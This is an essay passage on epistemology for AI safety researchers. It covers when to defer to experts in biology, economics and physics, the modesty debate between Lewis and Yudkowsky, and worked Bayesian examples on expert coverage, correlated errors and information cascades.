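# When AI safety should defer to experts in other fields

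## What it means to defer, and how an outsider can judge experts

AI safety is the study of how advanced artificial intelligence could do serious harm, through accident or misuse, and how to prevent it. Most people who work on it come from computer science, mathematics or philosophy, but their arguments usually rely on premises from other fields. The scenario in which an AI system gains power by building microscopic machines that copy themselves depends on a premise from physics about which machines are physically possible. The warning that a chatbot could help an amateur make a dangerous virus depends on a premise from biology about what stops amateurs today. The forecast that AI will make the world economy grow ten times faster depends on a premise from economics about what limits growth. Physicists, biologists and economists often take an unfavourable view of these premises.

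Deference means moving your belief towards what experts believe because they believe it, not because you have checked their reasons. A patient who takes a pill because a cardiologist recommends it is deferring, but a patient who reads the drug trials and comes to agree with the cardiologist is not. Deference comes in degrees, since an expert's opinion can shift your belief slightly or settle the matter. The alternative is first-principles reasoning, which means arguing from basic premises without relying on what specialists conclude. AI safety researchers have always been inclined to reason this way, partly out of necessity, since many of their questions concern machines that nobody has built.

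### Who counts as an expert

The natural person to defer to is a domain expert, someone with trained, tested competence in an established field such as virology or growth economics. But outsiders can find it hard to identify such people. In *Deference to Experts*, a survey of the philosophical literature, Worsnip distinguishes two conceptions of an expert. Under the status conception, an expert is anyone the public treats as a privileged authority on a subject, while under the reliability conception, an expert is someone with a record of being right about it.

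The advice to defer has a problem whether "expert" means someone with status or someone reliable. People with status are easy to find, but some are misinformed, some favour whatever wins grants, and a few lie, so status alone is not enough reason to believe them. Reliable people deserve belief more or less by definition, but they are very hard to identify. To check that someone has usually been right, you need an independent way of knowing the right answers, and if you have that you hardly need the expert. As a compromise, Worsnip suggests treating people with status as experts unless there are strong positive reasons to think them unreliable. That seems the sensible default for an outsider, though it puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to dissent.

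Grundmann's *Experts* gives a more exact account of what makes someone reliable. An expert on a subject at a given time has more of the relevant evidence than most people, reasons from it better, and is good enough at the subject in absolute terms because of those two advantages. Ptolemy was an expert astronomer in his day, although he put the earth at the centre. The absolute requirement excludes Franz Gall, who read personality from the shape of the skull, because nobody can do that competently. The definition also excludes a man who answers any mathematical question correctly by phoning a brilliant friend, because he could not produce any of the answers himself.

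Experts can be competent in their field without having considered a particular question. Coverage here means whether a field's experts have considered the exact question at issue, including its premise about advanced AI. An economist may spend thirty years studying growth without asking what would happen if machines could do every job. If economists have not considered that question, their silence is not a judgment on it. They also cannot have a consensus on it, if consensus means a view that the large majority of a field's experts hold on a question they have considered.

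### Should expert testimony replace your own reasons?

Philosophers disagree about what outsiders should do with their own arguments when genuine experts have considered a question. According to the preemption view, expert testimony replaces a layperson's own reasons rather than being weighed alongside them. Linda Zagzebski, who took the idea from Joseph Raz's theory of political authority, compares it to stopping at a red light. A driver may be in a hurry and may worry about a fine, but one who accepts the law's authority stops because the light is red, without weighing these considerations. According to Worsnip, Michael Huemer goes further and holds that ordinary people should not even try to assess the arguments on disputed public issues.

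The best case for preemption is Raz's argument from track records, which Lackey quotes in *Experts and Peer Disagreement* in order to attack. If you err more often than an authority on a range of questions, you might form your own view on each one and then give the authority's answer some extra weight. Your error rate falls to the authority's in the cases where that weight leads you to adopt its answer, but stays as high as before in the cases where you still disagree. You can match the authority's overall record only by deferring every time. Zagzebski adds an experiment with coloured lights. If a green light comes up 75 percent of the time, rats learn to bet on green always, and they are right 75 percent of the time. Humans try to guess the exceptions, so they bet on green only about 75 percent of the time. If their guesses are no better than chance, their expected score is 0.75 × 0.75 +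 0.25 × 0.25, or 62.5 percent.

Grundmann reaches the same conclusion with a different argument. A layperson who recognises that the expert has seen more evidence and reasons better from it has grounds to think that any departure from the expert's answer would come from worse reasoning. Those grounds undercut the layperson's own arguments, so the layperson still has them but they no longer support any conclusion.

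Lackey thinks experts are advisers, whose word is evidence to weigh with everything else, much as jurors weigh the experts whom each side calls. Her strongest objection concerns absurd testimony, such as a physician's prescription of 4,000 pills an hour for life. Zagzebski, who considers this case herself, says the patient may conclude that the physician is no authority. But the patient can reach that conclusion only by weighing the prescription against background knowledge about pills. Lackey also points out that Raz's argument does not require preemption even if it works, because someone who gives the expert's word so much weight that it always outweighs their own reasons will do exactly as well as someone who sets those reasons aside. A person could do better still by following the authority except when certain that the authority is wrong.

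That last suggestion is less secure than it looks, because Raz assumes that your judgment is no more reliable than usual when you refuse to defer. Lackey is right that it might be more reliable, since people tend to refuse when they feel surest. Whether feeling sure is a sign of being right depends on the person. Defenders of preemption grant that an ideal reasoner could give a little weight to private judgment, but they doubt that real people, who overrate themselves, could keep that weight small.

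On balance, Lackey has the better general theory, and the preemption view describes an important special case. As Worsnip points out, that view fits when there is a broad consensus, because it is hard to imagine nearly all the genuine experts in a field asserting something plainly absurd, and scientific truths often sound odd. It also fits when someone is not competent to assess the evidence. A person who cannot read climate data will only add noise by trying, and loses no usable evidence by leaving the data alone. An AI safety researcher who has never worked in a laboratory may be in the same position with a virology protocol. But testimony can replace your own reasons only on questions the experts have answered, and this limit on preemption matters a good deal for arguments about AI.

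### Five kinds of evidence about experts

All this assumes that the outsider has found the right experts. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can choose between two apparent experts who contradict each other, and lists five sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by people who judge expertise, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, works through the same list and concludes that a novice needs expertise to use any of it well.

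A novice can first look at how experts argue. Much of what an expert says is what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that a novice cannot tell whether it is true. But a novice can notice when one speaker answers every objection and the other does not, and can take this as a sign of the first speaker's greater mastery. Levy replies that it is mainly a sign of preparation. A well-briefed lobbyist will out-argue a working scientist who is not good at debate, and public arguments over climate change last partly because both sides seem to have good answers. Grundmann agrees with Levy, and the objection seems right.

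Agreement from other experts looks sturdier, and Goldman's treatment of it is the most exact part of the paper. Let H be a hypothesis and X an expert who believes it. How far a novice should move towards H depends on the ratio

P(X believes H, if H is true) ÷ P(X believes H, if H is false).

When a second expert, Y, concurs, the novice multiplies this by

P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) ÷ P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false).

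Suppose expert X believes four in five of the true hypotheses in a field and one in five of the false ones. That is a likelihood ratio of 4, so a novice who began at even odds on a hypothesis should move to 80 percent on learning that X believes it. If Y is equally good, ran a separate experiment and also believes it, the ratios multiply to 16 and the novice should be at about 94 percent. If Y is a disciple who believes whatever X believes, the second ratio is 1 and the novice should stay at 80 percent, however many such disciples there are. A disciple who follows X only 40 percent of the time also adds nothing, provided that rate is the same whether X is right or wrong.

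So the novice has to know how independent the experts are, and Levy says that novices cannot know this. Scientists constantly and properly rely on one another's judgment. A biologist with no special training in evolutionary theory will still doubt a result that conflicts with it, and will ignore whole lines of research because colleagues have abandoned them. How much reliance is healthy varies between subfields, and only an insider can tell when it has become herding. Dissenters often accuse experts of groupthink because they know that novices cannot check the charge.

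Appraisals by third parties, such as degrees, posts and prizes, help an outsider rule out obvious cranks, but in lasting disputes both sides have them. For example, Frederick Seitz, an ally of the campaign to cast doubt on climate science, had been president of the US National Academy of Sciences. Interests and biases are often easier for an outsider to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of reports with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. Levy accepts that money distorts judgment, but notes that scientists on the respectable side also depend on grants and seek prestige, and that a novice cannot measure which pressure distorts judgment more.

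Goldman puts most hope in track records. He argues that non-experts can check them too, because a statement that only experts can assess at one time may be easy for anyone to check later. In 2000 hardly anyone could say whether there would be an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to tell. A person who repeatedly gets such things right in advance must know something. Levy replies that disputes with such clear tests do not last, and that in the ones that do last, people also disagree about who has been right. Economists and epidemiologists still argue about what lockdowns did. Researchers have not settled whether the 2008 recession raised or lowered mortality, even though deaths are among the easiest outcomes to count.

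Levy concludes that people use Goldman's criteria to extend trust they already have. For example, someone who trusts universities comes to trust a professor, and then the professor's claim. People who trust a contrarian institute do the same from a worse starting point, and no checklist will reveal their mistake. Levy's practical advice is to "trust well", which Levy admits may not be very useful. Two critics, Simpson and Handfield (2025), interpret Levy as arguing in the book *Bad Beliefs* that people can rationally defer, without question, to anyone with expert status. Levy (2025) rejects this reading in *Being Rational about Radical Environmentalism*.

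The objection is strong for a bystander who has no sources they already trust, but weaker for someone in AI safety, who usually trusts universities and scientific journals already and relies on them for most purposes. Extending that trust to the biology department takes no special skill. If they withhold it on the one question where the biologists' view is inconvenient, they need to explain why. Grundmann offers a workable procedure along these lines. An outsider treats membership of a properly functioning science as a minimal sign of expertise, then looks for agreement among the members, and withdraws the trust if the science turns out to shut out dissent, as Soviet biology did under Lysenko. Levy's point about track records is a reason to prefer forecasts with a date and a clear test, because those leave less room to dispute whether they came true.

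### Trespassing, and questions that belong to several fields

Unlike the novices discussed so far, people in AI safety are often accomplished in another field. That creates a different problem, which Ballantyne (2019) named epistemic trespassing: passing judgment on questions in a field where you lack the needed evidence or skill. The standard example is Linus Pauling, the Nobel-winning chemist who championed large doses of vitamin C. Ballantyne objects to outsiders giving confident answers, but not to their looking into a question.

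Most trespassing is less flagrant than Pauling's and happens on questions that need evidence and skills from more than one field, which Ballantyne calls "hybridized" questions. For example, explaining the mass extinction at the end of the Cretaceous takes palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers, and any one of them who answers alone is partly guessing. Most questions about the effects of AI are also hybridized.

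Ballantyne argues for modesty about hybrid questions. If you accept an answer to such a question but know that another field has relevant evidence or skills that you lack, then you know that you did not form your judgment reliably. This gives you a reason to be less confident, even though you have learned nothing new about the question itself. The reason stands unless you have a defence, and Ballantyne considers three.

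Refusing to defer because the other field has nothing relevant to offer is fair against astrology, but people easily believe this of any discipline they have never studied. The LessWrong post *on epistemic trespassing and intellectual modesty* argues that Ballantyne's astrology example persuades only those who already think astrology is empty, and that anyone could dismiss religion or critical theory in the same way. If you refuse to defer because your own field's evidence is conclusive, you have to explain why everyone else is still arguing.

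Skills transfer to a new task when it shares a structure with the old one and the person knows it, but they transfer less well as the tasks grow further apart. This limits the defence that people in AI safety are most likely to give for trusting their own judgment in another field, which is that a good mathematician, for example, can pick up a growth model in an afternoon. Ballantyne cites psychology experiments on this. In one, people who had solved a puzzle presented as a medical problem failed to solve the same puzzle presented as a military one. In another, researchers had schoolboys fire BB guns at an underwater target and taught some of them how water bends light. When the target moved to a new depth, the boys who had been taught this adjusted faster. Ballantyne adds that general habits such as "consider alternative explanations" are of little use to someone who does not know enough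 to think of any. The mathematician may well follow the algebra of the growth model without knowing which of its assumptions the data have already cast doubt on.

Ballantyne leaves the trespasser some honest options. One is to learn the other field properly. Another is to make only a conditional claim, such as "if biologists are right that such-and-such is the obstacle, then an AI system with these abilities would remove it", which Ballantyne doesn't count as trespassing. A third is to work with someone from the other field, who can grant what Ballantyne calls an easement, meaning permission to enter it. How much this helps depends on the colleague. A biologist whom an AI safety group hired for already sharing its fears is a poor guide to what biologists in general think.

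Replies to Ballantyne differ. According to Levy, J. C. Watson thinks experts may question the conclusions of a closely related field. Hospitals depend on this. For example, a blood specialist in charge of a patient may overrule a cancer specialist's plan for a transplant because the patient cannot absorb enough food to survive it. Where fields overlap, competence in one brings some competence in the other, so the presumption of guilt seems misplaced. But this defence applies only to closely related fields. It could cover a computer scientist who questions some work in mathematical economics, but not one who questions virology.

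In *Mind the guardrails*, Levy and Varley think outsiders have the relevant skills and evidence more often than philosophers have recognised. But outsiders almost always lack a feel for how, and to whom, to defer within the new field: which opinions to take very seriously, and where to be careful about dissenting. Levy and Varley call these limits guardrails, and hold that people learn them mostly through long experience. This is probably the most useful of the criticisms for AI safety, because it explains a common failure, in which an intelligent outsider reads and understands the papers but builds an argument on one paper that insiders stopped believing ten years ago.

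In *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, on the blog Noahpinion, the economics blogger Noah Smith attacks the whole notion of epistemic trespassing and asks who decides which subjects belong to which experts. Ballantyne relies on philosophers of religion to count the biologist Richard Dawkins as a trespasser when he writes about religion, but it is not obvious why philosophers have a better claim to that subject than clergy or sociologists. In practice, experts certify one another. That usually works, but it sometimes produces what Smith calls epistemic squatting, in which a group claims authority over a subject without good grounds. Smith's examples are string theorists who kept promising tests of their theory, and a school of macroeconomists whose models bore little resemblance to the economy. Smith also says Ballantyne leaves out the benefits of trespassing, and cites a study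 that asked roofers, carpenters and inline skaters how to make safety gear that people would actually wear. Each group came up with more novel ideas for the other groups' problem than for its own.

Smith's point about squatting is a good one, and it is another example of the gap between status and reliability. The point about benefits supports less than Smith claims. Outsiders may hope to supply novel ideas, and Ballantyne never objected to that, but the roofers' study did not test whether the novel ideas were true. Smith's own examples also show the limits of the point, since by Smith's account it was mostly scholars in adjacent fields who exposed the squatters.

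The philosopher DiPaolo argues in *What's wrong with epistemic trespassing?* that trespassing is wrong because it abuses expert authority. A famous physicist's opinion on vaccines can mislead people in a way that a plumber's cannot. The same goes for a famous computer scientist's opinion on pandemics and a famous economist's opinion on what computers will never do.

### Who trespasses when the question is hybrid?

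When a question spans AI and another field, experts on either side can overstep, though people usually make this charge against AI safety researchers. Whether AI will bring explosive growth, for example, depends partly on how economies respond to cheap labour and partly on what AI systems will be able to do. A researcher who predicts explosive growth is making a judgment about economics, and an economist who predicts that growth will stay near 2 percent because machines will never do most jobs is making a judgment about AI. The economist may have no better evidence for that judgment than a layperson.

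Levy reserves the charge of trespassing for experts who settle a question outside their competence by assessing the evidence themselves rather than taking somebody's word for it. Levy also observes that climate science draws on physics, among many other subjects, so a physicist who makes claims about the climate is not automatically a trespasser. By this standard, an economist who takes engineers' word about AI and works out the consequences is not trespassing, and neither is an AI safety researcher who takes economists' word about bottlenecks and asks which of them software could remove.

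This suggests a way to read what specialists say about AI. When they accept the premise about advanced AI for the sake of argument and say what would follow in their own field, they have addressed the question and speak as experts. They may not be using their expertise if they reject the conclusion because they don't believe the premise. These two kinds of response are easy to confuse because the same specialist can give both, often in the same interview.

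Dividing the labour like this only works if each side has competent experts, and the AI side may not have them. An economist can defer to others about future AI systems, but nobody has experience with systems that do not exist yet.

### Where skill can grow

An outsider can estimate, without judging any of a group's claims, whether its members could have acquired real skill at a task. Daniel Kahneman, known for documenting errors of intuition, and Gary Klein, who studied professionals whose intuition works, wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* together to work out when intuition is reliable. They concluded that the environment must be regular enough to predict and that the person must have had the opportunity to learn its regularities, which takes long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, connect these two conditions by pointing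 out that experience can give accurate feedback only if the task is itself predictable.

Firefighting meets both conditions fairly well. Burning buildings behave in repeatable ways, an experienced commander has seen many of them, and a wrong guess becomes clear within minutes. When such a commander feels that a floor is about to collapse, it is wise to leave. People who pick individual stocks also get fast, clear feedback, because prices arrive every second and nobody disputes them, but their field lacks regularity. The future value of a single stock is close to unpredictable from anything the picker can see, so thirty years of practice produce little besides confidence. Long-range political forecasting also lacks regularity. A field can also have regularity without good feedback. The textbook chapter *Expertise* gives the example of judges, who do not get rapid feedback about the results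 of their parole decisions. Offenders may be fairly predictable, but without that feedback a judge has little chance to learn how to predict them.

A field can have regularities even when its outcomes are uncertain. Poker involves a lot of chance, but good players are still reliably better than bad ones, because the best move raises the odds of winning even when it loses the hand.

Among the specialists AI safety argues with, whether the two conditions hold depends more on the task than on the profession. A virologist has learned which step in a procedure will go wrong from hundreds of attempts that failed within days, but has had no such practice at predicting what amateurs will manage with an AI system five years from now. An AI safety researcher's hunch about how a far more capable system would behave is no more reliable, and is probably less reliable if the researcher has spent years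 among people who share it. Nobody's intuition deserves much deference on questions like these, so both sides have to show their reasoning.

The conditions apply to intuitive judgment, but experts also use other methods. A physicist who works out from the conservation of energy that a device cannot run does not need to have seen many similar devices fail. The calculation is credible because it relies on laws that other people have tested many times in other settings. It also applies to cases nobody has seen, provided that the laws hold there and the physicist has analysed the right device.

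## How much weight a consensus should carry

An outsider who has found a field of competent experts still has to decide how far to move towards their view. Two essays published within days of each other in 2017 gave nearly opposite answers. Gregory Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* argued that people should give their own view of a question hardly any special weight. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Inadequacy and Modesty*, the opening chapter of his book *Inadequate Equilibria*, argued that an outsider can often tell when the experts are wrong. Lewis was working on catastrophic biological risks at the time, and Yudkowsky was one of the first people to warn about advanced AI.

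### The case for strong modesty

Lewis begins with two people, Adam and Beatrice, who are equally good at recognising trees. They have shared all their evidence about one tree, but Adam still thinks there is an 80 percent chance that it is an oak, and Beatrice thinks there is a 40 percent chance. An onlooker who knows nothing about trees has no reason to favour either and should say 60. Over thousands of such trees, the onlooker would make smaller errors than someone who always sided with Adam. Adam and Beatrice know everything the onlooker knows, so they should say 60 too. Adam may feel that Beatrice has missed the significance of the leaves, but Beatrice feels the same way about him. Adam's 80 percent also already takes the leaves into account, so he would be counting them twice if he raised the average because of them.

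The argument for deferring gets stronger as more people contribute their judgment. If many people guess how many sweets are in a jar, and their guesses scatter around the true number, the typical error of the average guess shrinks with the square root of the number of guessers. The average of ten guesses is about three times as accurate as a single guess, and the average of a hundred is ten times as accurate. When some people are better placed to judge than others, their opinions should count for more. Lewis compares a layperson's opinion to a sundial and a specialist's to an atomic clock, because the sundial adds nothing if you can read the clock.

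Lewis also appeals to the poor record of people who reject expert consensus. Lewis's impression is that even people with a reputation for being right against the experts beat chance but are wrong more often than not. This is the weakest part of the case because it isn't based on a count. But Lewis describes an easily recognised mistake, in which someone takes an introductory economics course, learns that a minimum wage could price the least productive workers out of a job, and concludes that minimum wages are obviously harmful. Yet 38 economists polled in the United States split about evenly on whether a minimum wage hurts employment among low-skilled workers, and on balance they leaned in favour of a minimum wage. They all know the introductory argument, and presumably they also know something the student doesn't.

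Modest people can still think for themselves if they keep track of two probabilities that Lewis distinguishes. Your personal credence is the probability you reach by your own reasoning, and your all-things-considered credence is the one you hold after taking into account what others believe. An AI safety researcher might put the chance of explosive economic growth at 80 percent based on their own model, but at 30 percent after considering economists' views. They can keep working on the model and trying to persuade the economists while basing their decisions on the 30 percent.

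### Where incentives go wrong

Yudkowsky starts with financial markets. Hardly anyone can price a large company's shares relative to other shares better than the market does, because thousands of clever people are looking for errors in the price. Anyone who finds one can get rich, and their trades also correct the price. If you think you have spotted an error, you should doubt yourself, just as you should doubt a $20 bill that seems to have been on the floor of Grand Central Station for hours.

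Most institutions lack this machinery. Yudkowsky sorts their failures into three groups: decision-makers gain little from making the right decision, they cannot get reliable information, or everyone is stuck in an arrangement that nobody can improve by acting alone. For example, scientists might all prefer a different system of journals but know that whoever leaves the old one first will lose out on jobs. Under any of these conditions, people don't need to be geniuses to notice an error, and it can last for decades even if many of them know about it.

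The main example is Japanese monetary policy. Yudkowsky believed that the Bank of Japan was creating too little money and that this had cost the country trillions of dollars in lost output. A friend asked how a non-economist could know that, when Japan's slump might have had other causes, such as its ageing population. Yudkowsky answered that the Bank's governors received no bonus when the economy grew, and that nobody else could make money by correcting them because share prices already reflected the bad policy. He therefore saw no strong reason to presume that the Bank was right, and felt free to believe economics bloggers, above all Scott Sumner, who made a convincing case that it was wrong. In 2013, under a new governor, Haruhiko Kuroda, the Bank began creating money on a huge scale. According to Yudkowsky, Japan's real output, which had been falling, immediately grew by 2.3 percent.

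Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*, checked this against official figures. Real output had not been falling before 2013, except during the global recession a few years earlier. It grew by about 2 percent in 2013, but Barnett saw no clear change in the trend after Kuroda took over. The Bank did not reach its 2 percent inflation target in any lasting way until 2022. Others had noticed the shortfall much earlier. Shirai (2017), in *Super-easy monetary policy and reflating Japan's economy*, called the Bank's mission incomplete after four years, and Sumner's blog post *The actual problem* (2019) still described Japanese policy as far off course.

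Later estimates suggest the stimulus helped, but only modestly. In *Measuring Policy Effects since the Introduction of Quantitative and Qualitative Monetary Easing*, Haba, Izawa and colleagues (2025) used a large model of the economy to simulate Japan without the stimulus. They estimate that from 2013 to mid-2023 it raised the level of real output by 1.3 to 1.8 percent on average, and inflation by 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points. Japan produces roughly $5 trillion of output a year, so the gain was somewhat under $1 trillion over the decade. Sumner also thinks the policy raised output for a time but that "trillions" was excessive.

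These figures come from the Bank's own economists, who have an interest in the answer. Bloomberg's *Japan Stimulus Staved Off Years of Deflation, BOJ Study Says* (2024) reported a similar estimate and noted that the Bank's research generally favours its past policy. Kihara reported that when the Bank reviewed its record that year, the economist Hiroshi Yoshikawa objected that it blamed the public's ingrained expectations for the low inflation instead of questioning the theory behind the stimulus. Arab News' *Economists see BOJ’s policy review as insufficient* (2024) reported other economists' complaints that the review neglected side effects. By then the Bank owned more than half of outstanding Japanese government bonds.

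Yudkowsky was probably right that the Bank of Japan's policy had been too tight, but overstated the cost and misdescribed the test. The case is also weaker evidence against deferring to experts than it seems, because many economists agreed with Yudkowsky, so there was no consensus to defy. *Rethinking Japan's Deflation Trap* recounts that the economists Adam Posen and Paul Krugman were already suggesting inflation targets of 3 and 4 percent in 1998. Yudkowsky acknowledges that Nobel laureates had criticised the Bank, and that governments mostly try respectable proposals, so the ones experts most dislike are rarely tested.

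The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues in *Review of “Inadequate Equilibria,” by Eliezer Yudkowsky* that contrarianism can make sense when bad incentives stop an institution from adopting a sensible policy, even though many of the real experts may know better. That limit on deference is about right. In such cases the institution's behaviour is poor evidence of what experts believe. AI safety researchers are usually in a different position, because they want to reject what biologists or economists themselves believe.

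Academics have bad incentives too, but Lewis reasonably asks anyone who dismisses them on those grounds how they are any better. Drug companies want favourable results, but these are easier to get for a drug that works. Political bias may distort economics, but amateur economists also have political views, and they know less. Yudkowsky and Lewis mainly disagree about how often experts fail in ways that a careful outsider could avoid, and about whether outsiders can recognise those cases in advance. One success out of an unknown number of attempts cannot settle either question. Yudkowsky admits that he endorsed a theory about the causes of obesity that turned out to be badly wrong, and that he lost a bet with the same friend because he expected AI to improve more slowly than it did.

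### Does modesty undermine itself?

Strong modesty seems to defeat itself. Most philosophers who work on disagreement reject it, so a modest person should apparently defer to them and stop being modest. Lewis concedes that this is awkward and offers two replies. First, the critics may only mean that people are entitled to stick to their own view, not that doing so makes them more accurate. Second, milder theories have the same problem, because anyone who gives some weight to disagreement must also give some weight to disagreement about how much it should count. Lewis therefore recommends being modest on every question except whether to be modest.

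The philosopher Adam Elga proposed a similar exemption in 2010. David Christensen (2026), in *Thoroughly Modest Believing*, finds it hard to justify. The reason to be modest about philosophical questions is that able people who think hard about them often go wrong, and the case for modesty comes from the same kind of thinking. Anyone certain of that case has to explain how they found the truth when so many of their colleagues missed it.

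Christensen's alternative is to keep one's beliefs modest while doubting the theory that calls for modesty. Imagine a philosophy student who is 95 percent sure of her answer to a famous puzzle and drops to 75 percent on learning that only about 70 percent of specialists agree. Older students then persuade her that rational people ignore such evidence and trust their own minds. She now suspects that her 75 percent is irrational, but it isn't obvious that she should go back to 95.

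A modest student might say that going back would make her less accurate. Christensen thinks this defence often fails, because people also disagree about what makes a probability accurate. Suppose a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, with heads counted as 1 and tails as 0. If inaccuracy is the distance between the forecast and the outcome, a forecast of 0.6 has an expected error of 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48, while a forecast of 1 has an expected error of 0.4, so the sensible forecast scores worse than the reckless one. Squaring the distances reverses the ranking (0.24 against 0.4), but the student could meet experts who prefer the simple distance.

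Christensen concludes that the student needs no theory of accuracy. Suppose people short of oxygen feel clear-headed but get only one calculation in six right. If you learn that you are short of oxygen, your confidence in your latest answer should be about one in six, whatever you think rationality is, because the evidence about your reliability bears directly on whether the answer is right.

This reply seems correct and is enough for practical purposes. If outsiders' arguments about virology usually fail, an AI safety researcher has a reason to be less sure of their own, whether or not modesty is the right theory of belief. The reply also helps with a worry in the blog post *Epistemic modesty*. People who lower their confidence to allow for flaws in their reasoning could doubt the corrected reasoning in the same way, and continue until they believed almost nothing. With a known error rate,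 they can lower their confidence to match it and then stop. But the objection still weakens the strongest version of Lewis's thesis, because nobody should be very confident of such a sweeping and contested rule.

### When the experts have not considered the question

Even a strict follower of Lewis has to decide which experts to ask. Lewis suggests that in the early 1940s, explosives specialists would have denied that anyone could soon build a bomb many orders of magnitude more powerful than existing ones, while Manhattan Project physicists would have disagreed. The explosives specialists understood chemical explosives very well, but the answer depended on nuclear physics. Similarly, astronomers who thought space travel was impossible agreed with early rocket scientists about the acceleration it required, but had no expertise in whether a rocket could produce it. Lewis therefore considers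 a compromise, in which you divide a question into parts yourself and defer to the relevant experts on each part.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much coverage matters. Suppose your own argument leaves you at odds of 9 to 1 in favour of a claim, or 90 percent. You then learn that the experts reject it. If they have considered the question, they would reject the claim 5 percent of the time if it were true and always if it were false. Your new odds are

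9 × (0.05 ÷ 1) = 0.45,

which is a probability of about 31 percent. The experts have moved you from near-certainty to thinking that the claim is probably false.

Now suppose there is an even chance that the experts never considered the question, and that in that case they would have rejected the claim half the time whether or not it was true. The chance of rejection is then 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.275 if the claim is true, and 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 if it is false. Your new odds are

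9 × (0.275 ÷ 0.75) = 3.3,

or about 77 percent. Other degrees of doubt about coverage give these results:

| Chance that the experts considered the question | Probability of the claim after they reject it |
|---|---|
| 100% | 31% |
| 90% | 47% |
| 50% | 77% |
| 10% | 88% |
| 0% | 90% |

Even a small doubt about whether experts have considered a claim greatly reduces how much their rejection should count against it. If the claim is true, experts who have considered it will rarely reject it, so those who did reject it may well not have thought about it, even if that seemed unlikely beforehand.

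This reasoning is valid but easy to abuse. If you are 90 percent sure of a claim, you expect informed experts to accept it, so their rejection makes you suspect that they are uninformed. In the example, their answer lowers the chance that they considered the question from 50 percent to about 22 percent. For someone who began with no opinion about the claim, that chance would stay at about 50 percent. Overconfident people will therefore tend to conclude that the experts have not thought about the matter, and use that conclusion to protect their overconfidence. The starting odds on the claim matter just as much. If the argument deserved odds of only 3 to 1, and there were an even chance that the experts had considered the question, the probability of the claim after their rejection would be 52 percent.

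As a safeguard, outsiders should use evidence other than the experts' conclusion to judge whether the consensus covers the question. They can check whether the field has published on it, whether its members have answered it while granting the premise about advanced AI, and whether they can state the argument they reject. Lewis recommends showing the experts the argument, which should change their minds if it is as strong as you think. Until then, Lewis says, you should believe what you expect them to conclude after hearing it, with a discount for your own partiality. Lewis also passes on a suggestion for a bet in which an expert is paid to read a contrarian's case. A sceptic pays the fee if the expert changes their mind, and the contrarian pays it if not.

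Sometimes no experts have studied the question. Yudkowsky's wife had severe winter depression. A small lightbox did not relieve it, but a trip to sunny Chile did. Yudkowsky found no study of much brighter indoor light, so he spent about $600 on 130 bulbs. He reports that her symptoms mostly went away the first winter and partly the second. One patient without a comparison is weak evidence that the treatment works, but trying it was reasonable because doctors had not rejected the idea, as far as he could find, and a failed test would have cost little. Few questions about advanced AI can be tested so cheaply.

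The calculation also goes wrong if you count expert opinion twice. The odds of 9 to 1 must come from your own argument alone. If your argument gave you odds of 20 to 1 and you cut them to 9 to 1 because most economists disagreed, you have already counted their opinion and should not apply it again.

### How many opinions a consensus contains

Modest people cannot simply count how many people hold a view. Yudkowsky asks later in the book why they do not believe in God when most people do. Lewis gives God's existence a probability of about 10 percent, mostly discounting the majority because believers do not reach their belief independently. Lewis also discounts the philosophers of religion, most of whom are theists, suspecting that belief draws people into the subject. Such corrections take judgment, but simple statistics show how large they can be.

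Suppose that n experts estimate some quantity, that their errors are equally large on average, and that the errors of any two experts have a correlation of r. At r = 0, one expert's error tells you nothing about another's, and at r = 1 they all make the same error. If the variance of a single expert's error (its average squared size) is σ², then the variance of the error in their average is

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n.

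For m completely independent experts it would be σ² ÷ m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent experts that the group is worth:

m = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r).

If the errors of 100 experts correlate at 0.5, m is 100 ÷ 50.5, or about two. Adding more experts hardly helps, because m can't exceed 1 ÷ r. Even at a correlation of 0.1, 100 experts are only as accurate as about nine independent ones. The hundred people guessing at the jar were ten times as accurate as one person because their errors were independent. If their errors had correlated at 0.5, they would have been only 1.4 times as accurate.

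Experts' errors correlate because the experts read the same textbooks, use the same data and make the same assumptions. Growth economists, for example, all learn from a historical record in which no machine could do every job. If that record is misleading about advanced AI, it will mislead most of them in the same direction. The formula measures only what agreement adds, not how good each expert is, and two independent economists may still know far more about growth than any number of computer scientists.

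Goldman describes the extreme case, a disciple whose agreement adds nothing. Philosophers call his point the non-independence principle. The philosopher David Coady replied that people may choose carefully whom to follow. If a hundred biologists accept a colleague's result without repeating the experiment, and they are good at telling whose results hold up, their acceptance is evidence that the colleague is reliable. Coady is right, and this is part of why agreement across a healthy science is stronger evidence than agreement among only those who checked the result themselves. But the biologists' choices of whom to trust can be correlated too. If all hundred trusted the colleague because of the same prize, their agreement adds little more than one biologist's would.

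The same formula applies to agreement within AI safety. Many people in the field have read the same few authors and work at the same few organisations. They also tend to have joined because its central arguments persuaded them, while people who found the arguments weak went elsewhere, so agreement about those arguments partly reflects this selection. If the correlation between researchers' errors were 0.8, which is only a guess, 200 researchers would be worth 1.25 independent ones. One equally able outsider whose errors were independent of theirs would then add four-fifths as much information as all 200. Researchers who dismiss a consensus of economists as herding should be at least as suspicious of a consensus among their own colleagues.

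### How deference slows a group's learning

Deference can make a group's opinions correlate even when its members started with independent evidence. Suppose a hundred people judge a claim one after another. Each has private evidence that points the right way 70 percent of the time. They can see the earlier people's conclusions but not their evidence. If the first two both accept the claim, the third should accept it too, even if their own evidence points the other way, because two pieces of evidence outweigh one. The same is true for everyone after the third. Economists call this an information cascade. If the first two disagree, their evidence cancels out and the process starts again with the third.

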